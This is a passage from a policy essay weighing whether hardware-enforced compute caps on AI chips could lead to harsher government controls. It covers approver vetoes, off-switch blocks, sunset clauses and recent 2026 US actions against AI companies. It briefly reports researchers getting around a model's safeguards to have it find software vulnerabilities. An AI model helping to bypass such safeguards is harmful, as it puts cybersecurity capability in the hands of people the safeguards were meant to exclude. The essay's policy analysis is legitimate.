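Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring fewer approvers to extend the current ruleset than to approve a new one. If a single approver can extend it, nobody can use its expiry to force through a tighter one. But a state could then publicly agree to a tighter ruleset and secretly extend the old one for its own data centers. Requiring a majority for extensions makes this harder but brings back some of the risk of blackmail, because two of three approvers, for example, could refuse an extension until the third gave in.

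As a technical fix, they also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs. The processor could then block a second, conflicting ruleset or extension. They leave the details to future research.

### A baseline that works as a bill of rights

When a ruleset expires, the chip could revert to a baseline ruleset rather than lock completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It could allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world, as well as particular workloads that authorities had irrevocably approved, such as running a model they had judged safe. An owner who objected to a new ruleset could decline it and use the baseline.

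Suppose the baseline allowed anything on a cluster of up to 16 H100s. At half speed, that cluster could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year. A government could announce a cap of 10^22 operations, but the chips would not enforce it against the owners of small clusters. Among the limits discussed here, this baseline would protect small developers most directly, both from pressure to tighten a cap that some developers get around and from being refused a license. It would do little for a large developer, which cannot train a frontier model on 16 chips.

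The baseline's level is hard to choose, because a generous one leaves little for the cap to control and a very low one protects almost nobody. Bugs in the baseline would also persist, since an owner who benefits from a loophole has no reason to patch it. Authorities might approve a model and discover years later that it was dangerous. As algorithms improved, a 16-chip cluster would become more capable, and officials would probably regret the baseline just when small developers needed it most.

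### Rules about future rules

Approvers could also try to restrict what later rulesets may contain, which would require building the restriction into logic that no update could change. Aarne and Petrie think it would be difficult to define some worthwhile restrictions in technical terms, such as a ban on rulesets that disadvantage particular states.

A floor under the cap looks much easier, since the chip could reject any ruleset with a threshold below 10^25 operations. But engineers would also have to make the counting method permanent, including any mistakes in it, because officials could otherwise get around the floor by changing how the chip counts. If a new ruleset counted every operation ten times, a threshold of 10^26 would allow only 10^25 real operations.

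Here, a ratchet is a rule that lets restrictions loosen but never tighten. (In 2024, Petrie and his colleagues used the word for the opposite danger, that compulsory updates could make rules steadily more intrusive.) The simplest way to allow only loosening is to keep updates voluntary. Owners would install only updates that gave them more freedom, so nobody could later make their chips report to an authority. This would prevent officials from tightening restrictions on chips already sold, whether their reason was a leak, a precedent or a wish to use what they had built.

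Voluntary updates also let owners refuse security repairs, and a ratchet would stop governments from responding to new evidence of danger. A ratchet could also make the first step harsher, and so closer to the later restrictions it was meant to prevent, because a cautious government that could never tighten a rule would want to start with a very strict one. Aarne and Petrie imagine this happening after a major incident. The approvers would ban all workloads above a moderate size and then permit particular types one at a time. The new chips might go first to data centers that ran only approved models, while almost all the world's existing chips remained unrestricted.

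### An off-switch or a programmable processor

Another way to limit later uses is to build hardware that can do only one thing. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip that contains thousands of small security blocks and is meant to be useless to thieves and smugglers. Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, the block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it to an authorizer, probably through the owner.
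2. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit, then adds to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the piece of essential circuitry it controls.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuitry around them.

An off-switch block of this kind has fewer than 40,000 transistors and cannot inspect a model or be updated with new rules. A guarantee processor is a general-purpose computer with access to the chip's data, so someone who controls its updates could give it many new functions. If your main fear is that the hardware will be used for surveillance, the off-switch is the safer design.

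If the concern is that authorities will punish particular companies, the licensing block is more dangerous than a guarantee processor that applies one ruleset to every chip. The authorizer can withhold a license because a company trained too large a model, owes taxes or criticized the president, and the block will respond the same way in each case. Officials can therefore change why they use the hardware even if its function is fixed. The guarantee processor can do more things, but it is harder to use against a single owner.

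The off-switch also cannot enforce a compute cap by itself, because its blocks cannot identify which operations belong to the same training run. An authority would have to ration each owner's total computing, which would require a register of who owns which chips and many individual decisions.

Petrie's paper does not cover who the authorizer should be, but it mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as options. Requiring several independent parties to sign would protect against a stolen key, and could protect against abuse if the parties had different interests. The licenses might last only days, so a refusal would take effect sooner than under a three-month ruleset.

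Petrie suggests extending the design in later versions so that licenses permit only particular models or approved workloads and the blocks record what the chip has done. These changes would require new hardware, which would give opponents time to object, but they would also remove much of the protection that a single-purpose design offers.

### A tenfold cut on three kinds of chip

Suppose officials want to lower the cap from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. Running at half their peak speed, 1,000 H100s could reach the new limit in about four months. Reaching the old limit in the same time would take 10,000.

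If one government controls the chips, its agency changes the cap by signing a new ruleset. Every owner has to install it within three months or lose the use of the chips. A developer in the middle of a run above the new cap would have to finish before its current ruleset expired. Opponents would have the same three months to win a vote or a court order.

Suppose a cut to the compute cap needs signatures from four states, and each would independently approve it with a probability of 70 percent. The chance that all four approve is 0.7^4, or 24 percent. If any three signatures were enough, it would be 65 percent. Real governments would not decide independently, though. A frightening incident could persuade all four within weeks, so the veto would be weakest when a hasty cut was most likely.

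A veto over new rules protects a state much less if the old rules are hard to extend. Suppose three of four states sign a new ruleset and the fourth refuses. If one signature can extend the old ruleset, the fourth state signs the extension and the cap stays at 10^26. If an extension needs a majority, meaning three of the four, the fourth state can't extend the old ruleset alone, and the others can hold out until the deadline in the hope that it gives in. Their own chips would lock too, so the state that depended least on AI would have the advantage.

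No signature can change the threshold on chips where it is fixed. To lower it from 10^26 to 10^25, the government would have to make manufacturers build the new threshold into new chips, then wait years for those chips to replace the old ones. The old chips would still allow 10^26 for as long as they worked, and developers would have a good reason to keep them.

### The first chips would have only one keyholder

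The most promising of these limits depend on rival states sharing control, but one government would probably control the first chips. Petrie and colleagues describe a path in which export requirements come before the international agreement. Aarne and Petrie expect that the first versions may be improvised for particular chips and may not aim to satisfy every country. They also think a baseline ruleset would be very hard to build into early versions and might have to come later. So in the early years, the government that wrote the export rules might be able to tighten a cap about as easily as the single government in the example above.

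A state that was the only approver could later sign an update adding other states as approvers. It would have some reason to, because rivals might otherwise refuse to join an agreement or buy the chips. But it would also be giving up power over chips that foreign companies already relied on, and nobody could force it to share. If the design built the authorizer's key permanently into the circuit, as Petrie's off-switch does, sharing control would require new chips.

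Current American proposals fit this pattern. Newsroom America lists the tracking methods in the Chip Security Act as inspections, company attestations and location signals. All of them would help American officials apply American export law, and none would give another state a veto. The bill doesn't need a foreign veto because it doesn't cap training compute, but the lack of one would become a serious problem if Congress later used the same export rules to require hardware that could block training.

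One government could adopt some safeguards without a treaty. It could fix a minimum threshold in the circuit, give every chip the same ruleset, or divide the signing keys among a regulator, a court and a manufacturer. The key holders would have to be independent of one another. The Clipper chip's two key halves went to two agencies of the same administration, which would have offered little protection from a president who wanted both. Aarne and Petrie also recommend keeping enforcement hardware out of personal devices and writing protections against abuse into national law. A legislature could do both at the start.

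A law could also postpone the more dangerous hardware, which can block training. It could first require chips that only verify how their owners use them, and forbid blocking hardware until other states held some of the keys. An owner can refuse an illegal demand for verification, but supporters of a cap would need new hardware to enforce it later.

### Sunset clauses and courts

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters therefore have to win another vote to keep the law, whereas an ordinary law stays in force until opponents win a vote to repeal it.

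In American surveillance law, sunset clauses have sometimes ended a power, but Congress has more often renewed it. The Patriot Act of 2001 put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they expired in 2020. The National Security Agency used one of those two, Section 215, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection when Section 215 came up for renewal in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the program.

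Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and in the process they also collect many messages from Americans. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 deadline gave the program's supporters an opportunity to expand it, and the renewal widened the range of companies that had to cooperate.

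Section 702 expired in June 2026, after an attempt at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). McKinney's *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (2026) celebrated the lapse on behalf of EFF. But agencies could keep collecting data, because a court authorizes the collection each year and the current authorization had not yet run out (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). Until it did, companies still had a legal duty to hand over data. The government said that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on information from the program, which helps explain why Congress had renewed it so often.

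Legislators can also set a minimum term instead of a maximum. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal also reports that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach the act and two other export bills to the annual defense bill.

A sunset clause for a compute cap would need a matching provision in the chip. Otherwise, when the law expired, the chips would keep enforcing their last ruleset and then lock, unless someone signed a looser one. Engineers could build in a date after which the chip stopped enforcing the cap. The date would have to be fixed, because an owner who wanted the cap to end would block any message extending it. A date eight years after manufacture would work, and most chips would be well behind the frontier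 by then. They would still add to the world's supply of uncapped chips, which a government trying to hold capability constant would dislike.

Judges can stop an unlawful expansion if they act quickly enough. A lawsuit usually takes longer than three months, but a court could order an agency to keep renewing the old ruleset during the case. This works when the agency alone signs rulesets. If four states share control, an American court can give orders only to the American approver. If it ruled the existing cap unconstitutional, the other three states could each refuse to sign a looser ruleset, and chips in Texas would keep enforcing the cap.

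## What governments would do without the chips

Vetoes, fixed thresholds and sunset clauses make a cap less likely to lead to harsher controls. The slippery slope argument also fails if governments would probably impose those controls even without the cap. For example, a government that wants to punish an AI company may already have a faster way to do it than redesigning the world's chips.

### Weighing the slope against the benefit

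The risk that a first step (A) leads to a feared step (B) is a good enough reason to reject A only if

[P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] × H > N,

where H is the harm B would do and N is the net benefit of A, leaving aside its effect on B.

The result depends heavily on how likely B is without A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is 50, N is 8 and P(B | A) is 0.30. If B has a 0.20 chance of happening without A, then A adds 0.10 × 50 = 5 units of expected harm, which is less than 8, so the slippery slope argument fails. If that chance is only 0.05, A adds 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 units and the argument succeeds. The break-even chance is 0.14. Two people could therefore agree about how bad B is, how useful A is and how likely B is after A, but disagree about whether to adopt A.

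The same calculation raises A's value when A makes B less likely. If the probability of B is 0.35 without A and 0.30 with it, A prevents 2.5 units of expected harm, and its total value rises from 8 to 10.5.

This rule assumes that B would do the same harm either way, which may be wrong. Chips might enforce a limit on small training runs more gently than police raids would, or more harshly because fewer people could escape it. Let H₁ be the harm of B with the chips and H₀ the harm without them. The slope then defeats A if

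P(B | A) × H₁ − P(B | not A) × H₀ > N.

If the probabilities stay at 0.30 and 0.20 and H₀ is 50, chips that reduce B's harm to 30 make the left side 9 − 10 = −1, so A slightly reduces expected harm even though it makes B more likely. If the chips instead increase B's harm to 70, the left side is 21 − 10 = 11, which is more than A's benefit of 8. Supporters of the chips tend to think H₁ is lower than H₀, and critics tend to think it is higher.

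### Chains of steps

Many slippery slope arguments involve several steps. Suppose a government first caps only exported chips. It might then extend the cap to chips used domestically, lower it from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, and finally lower it to 10^24. If each of these three steps has a 0.5 chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching the last is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. People who find each step plausible often overestimate the probability of the whole chain.

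The chance shrinks less if the same cause drives every step. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of a frightening AI incident. If it happens, each step has a 0.8 chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 0.2 chance. Each step still has a 0.5 chance overall, but the chance of all three is now 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26, about twice the 0.125 it would be if the steps were independent. But such an incident could also happen without capped chips, so it raises P(B | not A) too.

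Multiplying the probabilities along one chain also leaves out other routes to B. If three independent chains each had a 0.125 chance of leading to B, the chance that at least one would lead there is about 0.33.

### Which world to compare

A government would probably adopt a cap only if it had become much more worried about AI, and that worry would also make it more likely to adopt B. An estimate of P(B | not A) should therefore assume the same worried government, but with the cap having narrowly failed to pass. People sometimes base the estimate on politics today, when few legislators want to limit training at all, and so overestimate how much the cap would raise the chance of B.

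Nobody can yet observe how a government would act without the chips, but recent American policy gives some idea of what it might do. Even an administration that campaigned against AI regulation has used severe measures.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was available to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, was available only to a small number of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

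The order was an "is informed" letter, which requires a particular company to get a license and takes effect without public rulemaking. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's guide, mentions letters to Nvidia as recently as 2025. According to Rozenshtein, the June order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

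The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it had a longer effect because Anthropic also promised the government more early access to future models for testing.

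President Trump's executive order of June 2 explicitly denied creating any mandatory licensing requirement. Ten days later, Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release in July. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system for AI models, though no single step created one.

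Anthropic had already been in a dispute with the administration over how the military could use its models. In February and March, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. They told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

These events are strong evidence that a government can shut out a disfavored company without capped chips, but they are weaker evidence about other fears. The June order stopped people from using a model that Anthropic had already trained, whereas a compute cap limits training itself. An administration willing to write to one company might not want to restrict thousands of small developers.

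### Bans on countries and on superintelligence

Governments also restrict whole countries' access to chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system that also capped the number of advanced chips particular countries could import. The Trump administration scrapped it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possible replacements, including a stricter worldwide licensing system and new controls on Southeast Asia or other centers of chip smuggling.

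Some legislators would go much further. In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed an AI safety law. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, it would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws protecting people from AI's dangers.

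In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules for it. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

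A definition like this could apply very broadly. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A compute cap is much narrower, since it depends on a number that a developer can calculate before starting a training run.

Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Still, the bill shows that politicians who want drastic restrictions aren't waiting for special hardware, since its sponsors rely on criminal penalties, a regulator and export controls.

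### The case for acting early

Supporters of chip controls argue that governments will demand oversight of AI once it frightens them, and will oversee it badly if they haven't prepared. Barnett, a researcher at the institute behind the draft treaty that would ban large training runs, gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Closing Window*. He wants governments to keep the ability to restrain AI even if they don't want to use it yet.

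He lists 15 ways in which they could lose that ability and rates how easily each could be undone. He considers four reversible, such as AI companies gaining political influence, and six difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places that governments can't track. He rates the other five as almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model.

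The last of these shows why Barnett thinks waiting is risky. The best openly available models take up only about a terabyte, so anyone can copy them onto an ordinary hard drive. Developers also make many copies during training. Even if a company deleted a dangerous model, a rival state could not be sure that no copy survived. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so a government that waits for a clear warning may get it too late.

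He recommends several measures for now:

- Governments would find out who holds large stocks of AI chips and act harder against smuggling.
- New chips would contain location tracking that owners could not switch off, and would have to prove where they were in order to work.
- Governments would limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing from cloud companies.
- Export controls would keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places.

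Barnett says that acting now would have relatively small downsides and would not halt AI development. That seems right for a large cloud company, but a university laboratory that could no longer buy its own chips would have lost something important before any cap existed. The tracking he wants would also lock chips to a location as well as check where they are.

A deeper problem with defending these measures as a way to keep options open is that governments would hold the options, and people who make slippery slope arguments fear how governments will use them. Barnett writes that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. That is a good reason for someone unsure how much restraint AI will need to build the infrastructure early, but it also supports opponents' fear that a government with a mild cap would have most of what it needed for a harsh one.

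O'Gara and colleagues make a more modest version of the argument. They want to create tools that governments can choose to use or not, and they point out that hardware takes so long to develop that engineers can't wait until a policy requires it. This is a strong argument for research, which doesn't put a mechanism in anyone's chips, but a much weaker one for installing the mechanism in every new chip, since that would make it much easier for governments to decide to use it later.

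### Would chips replace blunter controls?

H₁ would be lower than H₀ if the chips let governments replace broad bans with narrow rules. O'Gara and colleagues argue that chip mechanisms could reduce the need for expansive export controls. Suppose American officials believe that smugglers are sending chips to China through a third country. Without reliable tracking, the officials might restrict sales to everyone in that country. If chips could prove their location and someone could deactivate those that reached China, honest customers in the third country could keep buying them.

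Existing bans fail to stop smuggling and also harm legitimate buyers. Kellerman cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, about 10 percent of the country's capacity for training AI, and points to evidence that some chips travel through Singapore. The Commerce Department added Singapore and other countries to its license requirements in November 2026, so a legitimate Singaporean buyer might gain from better tracking.

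O'Gara and colleagues think governments might need extremely high confidence in the chips before relaxing existing controls, and would probably still want several layers of defense. They consider it more feasible that the chips would keep export controls from spreading to more countries.

Their example depends on location tracking and remote deactivation, not on counting operations. A compute cap would replace less of what export controls do, because the United States also restricts chips to hinder adversaries' military and surveillance uses, many of which need far less than 10^26 operations. Chips that could not train a frontier model might still run a surveillance system, so the United States would have reason to keep the ban.

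A cap might not replace other rules on AI models either. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* calls compute a screen for risk rather than a definition of it, and recommends combining any threshold with tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reports and other checks.

The argument that governments would replace the chips with other controls is strongest for international agreements. Barnett points out that if rival states did not trust chip monitoring, they might have to switch off or physically disconnect their chips and let one another's inspectors confirm it. Both sides would then lose the use of their existing AI models as well as the ability to train new ones. If two states had already decided to stop large training runs, chips that both trusted would let them keep running their existing models, so they would give up much less.

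The June order offers an instructive comparison. Commerce wanted to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic lacked a way to identify them, so Americans lost access too. A more precise tool would have made the control narrower. (The missing tool was a check on users, which a capped chip would not have provided.)

A narrower control might also have lasted longer. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted to settle quickly because a prolonged ban could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. If only foreigners had lost access, fewer American customers would have complained and officials would have had less reason to hurry.

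### What critics prefer about ordinary bans

Critics of the chips can concede that governments will sometimes impose harsh controls and still prefer bans and orders to a rule in hardware. A ban or an order is usually visible, people can challenge it in court, and officials have to spend money and effort to enforce it. A chip applies its rule automatically, even in countries whose citizens had no say in it.

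Ordinary controls can also be hard to see. Commerce sent its June letter confidentially. Users noticed within hours that the models were gone, but they learned the exact legal grounds only when Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for new AI models in August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. A ruleset for chips could be more open if the law required officials to publish it, though a decision to refuse one owner a license could be just as hard to see.

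The record in court is mixed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin struck down Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, six months after the administration first announced it. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that she found a violation of the company's constitutional rights.

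No court ruled on whether the June order was lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it might not have been. The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, but applied to every foreign national. People who send questions to Fable 5 also never see the numbers that make up the model, so it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything to them. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, sued on June 23 to have the order thrown out. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane.

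Before that order, an essay in Just Security had predicted that the courts would immediately block any mandatory permit system without a plausible basis in statute. But Commerce relied on an existing export law and lifted its order before a judge could decide, and OpenAI agreed to the government's request, so it had no order to challenge.

The cost of enforcement depends on how many people the government has to control. The June order cost very little because Commerce wrote one letter and Anthropic did the rest of the work. The government would spend far more to find everyone who owns 100 powerful chips, inspect their buildings and prosecute those who trained too large a model. Small developers are protected now because enforcing a limit on them would be so expensive, and capped chips would remove much of that expense.

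Governments can also exert some control abroad without the chips. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the June order cut off allied governments from a model important to their security. The order could do this because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. It would not have affected a foreign company running an openly available model on chips it had bought.

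Chips with a license requirement would extend American power to the computers that use them. Kellerman compares this to the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. The jet has no secret kill switch, despite rumors, but it depends on the United States for constant maintenance and software updates. An ally that lost this support could keep flying for a while, whereas a chip would stop working on a known date, when its license expired, giving its owner much less time to find an alternative.

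This danger would remain even if both sides helped make the hardware. Aarne and Petrie consider a design in which two rival blocs each build protections for the other's chips. They think this could work for the outer enclosure but probably not for the guarantee processor, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips without warning.

### Which fears depend on the chips?

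The difference that capped chips make varies a great deal from one feared step to another.

| Feared step | How a government could take it without capped chips | What capped chips would add |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting out an American AI company | An order to the company, its customers or its cloud provider | Little, unless the company defied the order |
| Cutting off a country | Refusing export licenses and ending online access | Control over chips the country already owns, if they need licenses |
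| Restricting small developers | A law enforced through inspections and prosecutions | Automatic enforcement on every capped chip |
| Monitoring what customers compute | Reporting duties for cloud companies | Little at first, because the chips only count operations |

For an American company, P(B | not A) is already high, since the government has acted against Anthropic twice in one year. Capped chips could still increase the harm, because a company that lost its operating licenses might be unable to run anything. In June, Anthropic kept its computers and could work on a new filter for Fable 5.

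The fear about foreign chip owners depends much more on the hardware. An export ban stops future shipments, but a data center in Brazil can keep using the chips it has. To stop those chips without a built-in mechanism, Washington would have to persuade the Brazilian government, threaten the owner with sanctions or damage the machines. It would hesitate to do any of these to a friendly country over a minor dispute. Withholding a license the chips need to run would be far easier, unless other states could issue one.

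Restrictions on small developers depend on the chips too, because there are so many people to control. Without special hardware, a worried government could still ban training runs above 10^24 operations, but it would struggle to enforce the ban and might not bother to pass it. So P(B | not A) could be low in this case, and building the chips could make B considerably more likely.

That would change if governments followed Barnett's advice to limit small buyers' chip purchases. Small developers would then rent nearly all their computing from a few large cloud companies, and a government could restrict them by writing to those companies, as it wrote to Anthropic. Capped chips would add much less to its power over small developers, who would already have lost most of the protection of owning hardware.
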